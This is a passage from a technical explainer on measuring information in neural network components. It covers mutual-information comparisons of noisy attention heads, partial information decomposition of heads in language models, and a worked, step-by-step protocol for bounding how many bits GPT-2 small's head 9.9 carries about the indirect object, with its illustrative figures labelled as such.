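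All three networks trained at β = 10 from different random starts had a head that seemed to respond to repetition. To compare the heads directly, Murphy used a measure from earlier work with Dillavou and Bassett, *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces* (2024). Let X be the identity of a patch in its picture, and let U and V be the noisy messages from two heads. Because the noise in the two heads is independent once X is known, the information they share is

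I(U;V) = I(X;U) + I(X;V) − I(X;U,V)

The three terms on the right are easier to estimate, since the encoder gives the exact probability of each message for each patch. Murphy then divides by the information that each head shares with itself:

NMI(U,V) = I(U;V) / √[I(U;U′) I(V;V′)]

Here U′ and V′ are second messages from the same heads about the same patch, drawn with new noise. Suppose two heads each encode the same fair coin flip correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Their messages match 82% of the time and share 0.32 bits. Two messages from the same head also share 0.32 bits, so the normalised mutual information (NMI) is 1, meaning the heads encode the same thing and differ only in their noise. If they encoded two independent coin flips, the NMI would be 0.

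The repetition heads from the three starts had a high NMI. The same signal appeared more weakly at β = 4 and β = 1. Beyond that, few of the 14 heads active at β = 1 closely matched any of the four active at β = 4, so the early heads do not simply stay the same while new ones become active. In the research sprint described earlier, any two layers that preserved the input looked identical. NMI avoids this problem because each channel's noise limits how many inputs it can distinguish.

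### Measuring the model or making it measurable

These measurements are clear, but they describe networks trained with a penalty on communication. An ordinary vision transformer has no noise, so it has no comparable value for each head. Even at β = 0, the added encoders and decoders remain, and accuracy stays slightly below that of the unmodified model. Murphy tested the response to copied patches only in the restricted networks, so the same signal may or may not be important in an ordinary one. Each value of β also required training a new network for 1,000 passes through the training data.

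Adding noise to a finished model, as IBCircuit does, keeps the weights one wants to explain, but the model then runs with noise that was absent during training. Murphy gives this mismatch as the reason for building the bottlenecks in from the start.

The numbers from the two main studies can't be placed on one scale:

| | Conklin and colleagues | Murphy |
|---|---|---|
| Component | All layers, averaged | One head, or the sum over heads |
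| Information about | A short label, such as the current token | The head's own output before noise |
| Relation to the true value | Lower bound, apart from sampling error | Upper bound |
| Why the value is finite | Short labels and 100 blurred directions | Noise that is part of the network |
| Unit | Share of log 100 | Nats per patch |

A score of 0.15 in the first column and a value of 1 nat in the second happen to be similar when converted to bits. But the score measures how clearly a model's states separate tokens, while the value in nats is an upper limit on how much information a head can pass on about anything.

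### Other measurements of heads and neurons

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues studied pairs of attention heads in ordinary language models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They measured how much information the lengths of two heads' outputs at one token give about the same two lengths at the next token. An extension of partial information decomposition divides this information into 16 parts, of which they used two, the information that is synergistic at both tokens and the information that is redundant at both. Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in early and late layers were mostly redundant. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

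They then switched off heads, starting with the most synergistic, and this changed the models' predictions more than switching off heads in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also lowered scores on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads. They also trained only half of the heads in a small mathematics model. With reinforcement learning, training the more synergistic half gave the best results, but with ordinary supervised training there was no significant difference.

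*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* calls this synergistic core causally necessary for tasks that require integration. The ablations show that the selected heads matter, but not that synergy is the reason, because the selection also favours middle layers, while the random heads come from all layers. Comparing more and less synergistic heads within the same layer would help separate the two effects, as it did for neurons in the image classifiers. The decomposition also uses Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy, under which two independent coin flips share a bit. The target is the heads' own later activity, so the synergy may be unrelated to the task.

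*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) reports redundancy among heads in the first layer of GPT-2 and BERT. In BERT, all pairs had nearly the same score, 6.215, which equals their mutual information under the paper's approximation. This is very close to ln 500, the number of nats any two heads would share if the estimate used 500 different inputs and each head mapped them to 500 different values. Three such heads would also share less in total than the sum of their pairs, which the paper interprets as higher-order redundancy. The uniform score may therefore reflect the number of inputs more than anything specific to BERT.

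Other work follows information through a model's output instead of its components. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) finds that the information in a reasoning model's states rises sharply at certain points in its written reasoning. The states at those points mostly decode to words expressing reflection or transition, such as "Hmm" and "Wait". The method locates these points but doesn't identify the heads or neurons responsible.

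Single neurons allow the simplest measurements. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) looks for neurons that track position in the text. It reduces each neuron to on or off and computes

I(neuron; position) = (1/T) Σ p(state|position) log [p(state|position) / p(state)]

where T is the text length, 2,048 tokens, and the sum runs over both states and all positions. Counting works well here. With 1,000 texts, the usual correction for bias is only 0.0005 nats. A neuron that is on for exactly the first half of every text scores 1 bit, the maximum. But one that is on only at the very first token scores 0.006 bits, although position determines its state completely, because its state has very little entropy to begin with. A ranking by mutual information would place it far below a neuron that follows position loosely over the whole text.

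*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) repeats the measurement on GPT-2 medium and finds position neurons with varied patterns, concentrated in the first three layers. This is somewhat surprising, because the model already adds a learned vector for each position to its input and could have stored the same patterns in those vectors.

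## How would one measure a single attention head, step by step?

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the model's ability to identify indirect objects to a circuit of 26 of them. In this task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three of the 26 heads, called name movers, attend from the last token to the indirect object ("Mary") and copy its name towards the output. One is head 9.9, the tenth head in the tenth layer, since the numbering starts at zero. Its output is a vector of 64 numbers, and the aim is to measure how many bits this vector carries about the indirect object's name. If the name is one of 16 equally likely names, the most it can carry is log₂ 16, or 4 bits.

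The measured values for this head are invented, and each is labelled illustrative. The calculations about the prompts are exact, and results from named papers are real.

### Choosing prompts without shortcuts

Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates, 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. Every prompt ends in "to", so the last token carries no information about the answer. For this measurement, a researcher picks 16 names that are one token long. Each prompt uses two of them, one for the indirect object and one for the subject, which appears twice.

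The order of the names matters a great deal. The table shows how much four idealised heads would carry about the indirect object.

| What the head writes | Indirect object always first | Both orders equally common |
|---|---|---|
| The indirect object's name | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Whichever name comes first | 4 bits | 1.05 bits |
| Both names in order, but not which one repeats | 4 bits | 3 bits |
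| The subject's name | 0.09 bits | 0.09 bits |

With a fixed order, the first three heads are indistinguishable, so the prompts need both orders. The subject's name carries 0.09 bits because it rules out one of the 16 candidates. Drawing subjects from a separate list would remove this small shortcut but create a larger one, because each name would then reveal its role and the third head would carry 4 bits again.

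The maximum also depends on how often each name appears. If one name appeared in half of the prompts and the other 15 shared the rest equally, the maximum would fall to 2.95 bits. The researcher must also draw names independently of the template, place and object. Otherwise a head that tracks only the template would carry information about the name.

Two of the templates have no place or object, so each gives only 480 different prompts with 16 names. A random draw of 20,000 prompts would include each of these prompts nearly three times on average, so identical prompts would end up in both the training and the test data. Dropping the two templates leaves 13, which give about 2.5 million different prompts with 20 places and 20 objects.

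### Choosing the vector and the target

The researcher records the head's mixture of value vectors at the last token, before a matrix expands it to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. The target Y is the correct name.

The model's output Ŷ would be a different target. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of GPT-2 small on this task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. Wang and colleagues found that the model scored the correct name above the subject's in 99.3% of examples, but gave the correct name an average probability of 49%. Words other than the two names evidently take much of the remaining probability. A study of Ŷ must therefore specify whether it means the top token, the preferred name or the full set of probabilities.

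The mutual information is finite without added noise because Y has only 16 values. It may still be uninformative, since the exact vector from this head, like those from most other heads, probably identifies the prompt and so carries all 4 bits. It is more useful to measure how much information about Y a specified decoder can recover.

### Why a probe works where counting fails

Reducing each of the 64 numbers to "high" or "low" leaves 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so even all 2.5 million prompts could fill only a tiny fraction of them. If each sampled prompt has its own pattern, the plug-in estimate is close to 4 bits whatever the labels are.

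A linear probe with 16 outputs has only 1,040 trainable numbers: 64 weights and a constant for each name. The researcher trains it on 10,000 prompts, uses another 2,000 to choose the penalty on its weights, and tests it on 8,000 more. No prompt appears in more than one set. If the test cross-entropy is 0.80 bits (illustrative), the probe bound gives

I(T;Y) ≥ 4 − 0.80 = 3.20 bits

apart from sampling error. To limit that error, the researcher mixes the probe's probabilities with 1.6% of a uniform distribution, which gives every name at least 0.1%. No test prompt can then cost more than 9.97 bits. McAllester and Stratos's confidence interval allows an error of 0.15 bits at 95% confidence, so the guaranteed amount is 3.05 bits (illustrative). This is just above the 3 bits available from a head that writes both names without their roles.

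In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) recommend the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. That is correct for mutual information, but they also see a need to define how easily information can be extracted, as usable information does. A linear probe is a reasonable choice for a name mover because GPT-2 also rescales its final stream and then applies a linear map to get word scores. Comparing this probe with one that has a hidden layer shows how much the linear probe misses.

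### Checking the estimate

After the researcher shuffles the names among the prompts and retrains the probe, the bound should be zero or slightly negative. In a similar test, *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that probes trained on shuffled labels had average accuracies between 49.8% and 50.2% on a yes/no task, while those trained on the real labels reached almost 100%. A clearly positive bound would suggest a leak between training and test data or an error in the code.

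Ordinary label shuffling also destroys any shortcut, so it cannot show how much the shortcut contributes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes still beat the controls in all 50 comparisons. For head 9.9, shuffling labels among prompts with the same subject would preserve the 0.09-bit shortcut. If the control probe recovered a full bit, the prompts would contain another shortcut.

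**Growing samples.** The bound should level off as the training set grows. These illustrative values lie on a straight line when plotted against 1/N:

| Training prompts, N | Bound |
|---|---|
| 1,250 | 2.50 bits |
| 2,500 | 2.90 bits |
| 5,000 | 3.10 bits |
| 10,000 | 3.20 bits |

The line reaches 3.30 bits at 1/N = 0, which is an estimate, not a guarantee, of what the linear probe could recover with unlimited data. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, use a similar procedure for critics. They divide the data into one to ten equal parts, estimate the information in each part and extrapolate to infinite data. If the points do not follow a line, they report that the information could not be estimated. On pairs of noisy digit images that shared only their class, they obtained 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 samples, against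 a true value of about 3.3.

A researcher can also run the whole procedure on synthetic 64-dimensional vectors that carry a known amount of information about the name. For example, 80% of the vectors can encode the name and the rest a recognisable blank, with unrelated variation filling the other dimensions. The true value is then 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 bits. A result well below 3.2 means the method misses information at this sample size, while a result clearly above it means the supposed lower bound is wrong.

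The synthetic tests should include spread-out and distorted signals, because matching the number of dimensions is not enough. Abdelaleem and colleagues constructed pairs of 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits of information. A few hundred samples were enough when the dependence ran through ten underlying dimensions, but about 100,000 were too few when it was spread over all 500. Foresti and colleagues found that an invertible distortion of the data can also make an estimator inaccurate.

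The second estimator should make different assumptions. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) measures how much a transformer's internal task vector reveals about which task the transformer is performing. It treats the vectors for each task as normally distributed, computes the entropy within each task from a formula and estimates the overall entropy from 1,000 random draws. For head 9.9, this method would use one normal distribution per name.

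If the estimate from the fitted normal distributions were 3.4 bits (an illustrative figure), it would roughly agree with the probe. A result of 1.5 or 3.9 bits would need an explanation. The normal distributions might fit badly, or the linear probe might miss a nonlinear code, which the probe with a hidden layer could reveal.

Mechanistic Validity's *C01 — Mutual Information*, a recipe for measuring circuit heads, instead suggests binning or the Kraskov nearest-neighbour estimator. Both are risky with 64 dimensions. It also interprets equal information across heads as a distributed representation without specialisation, but equal values could just as well mean that the estimator has reached its ceiling for every head.

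*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan that appeared to find social emotions in a dead fish, shows that a probe can predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from an untrained BERT model with random weights. The information comes from the text, and random weights do not remove it.

The name task has the same problem. An idealised untrained head that attends equally to every token outputs an average in which the indirect object appears once and the subject twice. If the value vectors keep the names distinguishable, an unrestricted decoder can identify the name that appears once and recover all 4 bits. A linear probe recovers only 0.92 bits, because any weight that favours a name when it appears once favours it even more when it appears twice. If the trained head scored no higher than the untrained one, the measurement would be no evidence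 that training had made the name easier to read.

Randomising only some layers, or using a partly trained model, gives a more specific comparison. Pimentel and colleagues similarly compared BERT's vectors with representations that ignored context. BERT gave a higher estimate than these in only five of 11 languages when the task was to identify parts of speech, because the word alone usually reveals its part of speech.

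**Several noise levels.** Finally, the researcher adds noise to the recorded vector and retrains the probe at each level. The noise has the same strength in every direction, expressed as a share of the average standard deviation of the 64 numbers. These illustrative results compare head 9.9 with another head that has the same bound without noise:

| Noise | Head 9.9 | Other head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 bits | 3.20 bits |
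| 0.1 | 3.18 bits | 1.10 bits |
| 0.3 | 3.05 bits | 0.20 bits |
| 1 | 1.90 bits | 0.02 bits |

The second head encodes names in tiny differences, so a claim that it carries 3.2 bits would depend on almost noiseless readings. Adding independent noise cannot increase the true information. If the bound rose substantially after noise was added, the original probe was probably overfitting or poorly trained.

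### Testing an estimator against the rules of information

When the true value is unknown, an estimator can still reveal errors by breaking known rules. Song and Ermon proposed three tests:

1. Independence: the estimate should be zero for unrelated variables.
2. Data processing: processing a variable should not increase the estimate, and adding a processed copy alongside the original should leave it unchanged.
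3. Additivity: two independent copies of the problem should give twice the estimate.

The tests used handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). One variable was an image and the other was its top rows. The estimate should be zero when no rows are visible, and it should not fall as more rows appear. The data-processing test added a second copy of the image to the first variable and a version of the top rows with three fewer rows to the second. The additivity test used two independent images together as the first variable and the top rows of both as the second.

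| Method | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | passed | passed | failed |
| MINE | passed | failed on digits | failed |
| SMILE | passed | passed | failed |
| Generative model | failed | failed on photographs | almost perfect |

The critics passed the additivity test only when very few rows were visible. With many rows, their estimates hardly changed when two images were joined, although they should have doubled. *DEMI* (2020) repeated the tests on digits and found that all its methods did well on the data-processing test except SMILE without a cap on extreme ratios, whose estimates varied too much. Without the cap, SMILE approaches MINE, so the two findings are consistent.

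For head 9.9, shuffled labels already test independence. To test data processing, the researcher can append a copy of half of the head's 64 numbers, which should leave the bound at 3.20 bits. To test additivity, the probe reads the vectors from two independent prompts and predicts both names, a choice among 256 pairs. The result should be 6.40 bits, but this probe has 33,024 trainable numbers and may need far more data. InfoNCE with 64 candidates would fail this test because its maximum is 6 bits.

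An estimator can pass all three tests and still be inaccurate. For example, one that always returned half of the true information would pass. Song and Ermon accept this because many applications only need to increase or reduce information, but a claim about the number of bits in a head also needs the synthetic data.

### Adding a second head

Head 9.6 is also a name mover, so it may duplicate head 9.9. The researcher trains one probe on head 9.6 and another on both vectors together. Suppose the results are 3.20 bits for head 9.9, 2.90 for head 9.6 and 3.50 for both (all illustrative). Then

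redundancy − synergy = 3.20 + 2.90 − 3.50 = 2.60 bits

The difference between redundancy and synergy does not determine either amount, but the single-head values limit both. If all parts are non-negative, redundancy is at least 2.60 bits. It cannot exceed the 2.90 bits in the less informative head, so synergy is at most 0.30 bits.

These limits would be exact for true mutual information, but the three values used in the calculation are lower bounds. If the joint probe missed 0.4 bits more than the separate probes combined, the calculation would overstate the difference by 0.4 bits. The joint probe has twice as many inputs, so its learning curve needs particular attention.

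Other pairs could be synergistic. One head might write both names in order, while another writes only whether the first or the second name is the indirect object. The first head carries 3 bits about the answer and the second carries none, but together they carry all 4. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found four heads in GPT-2 that steer the name movers away from the subject by sending signals about its identity and position. A head that sent only these two signals would carry at most 0.09 bits about the indirect object's name. Yet when the researchers replaced the four heads' outputs with versions that reversed both signals, the average logit difference in favour of the correct name fell from 3.55 to −3.16.

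### Testing whether the model uses the head

A high probe bound does not show that later layers use the name, but an ablation can test whether they do. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over prompts that used the same template but each contained three unrelated names. This removes information about which names appear and which one repeats, but preserves what the template's grammar contributes. They preferred this to setting the output to zero, which gave noisy results.

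Even this test can be misleading. Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The model may therefore normally use head 9.9 even if removing it has little effect. Path patching can measure the head's direct contribution. The researcher replaces head 9.9's output with its output from a prompt with other names, and holds every other head at its original activation so that none can compensate. As an illustration, patching the direct path might lower the logit difference by 0.9, while ordinary ablation lowers it by 0.1.

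The sign of a head's effect also matters, because mutual information does not distinguish support from suppression. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but lower their scores, and a probe could probably read the name from their outputs too. Removing one direction within a head does not settle whether the information is necessary, a point *Refit the Probe* makes in its subtitle. A new probe might find the name in the remaining directions.

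### Stating the result

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers specify the task, report the remaining error and uncertainty, and compare their findings with explicit baselines. They should also disclose how they chose the head. If they searched all 144 heads for the highest score, they need fresh prompts for the final measurement, because the winner's score is partly luck. A complete statement for head 9.9, with illustrative results, could read:

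We drew prompts from 13 templates, with 16 equally likely names and both name orders equally common. We trained a linear probe on 10,000 prompts to predict the correct indirect object from the 64-dimensional output of GPT-2 small's head 9.9 at the last token, then tested it on 8,000 different prompts. On this distribution, the head's output carries at least 3.05 of the 4 possible bits about the indirect object (95% confidence; point estimate of the lower bound, 3.20 bits). The confidence level accounts for the sampling of test prompts, but not for retraining the probe or the language model. The same procedure gave 0.9 bits for an untrained network and none for shuffled labels. A normal-distribution model gave an estimate of 3.4 bits, which is not a bound. Patching the head's direct path to the output lowered the logit difference by 0.9, while ablating the head and letting other heads' outputs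 change lowered it by 0.1. We chose the head from earlier work, before we saw these prompts.
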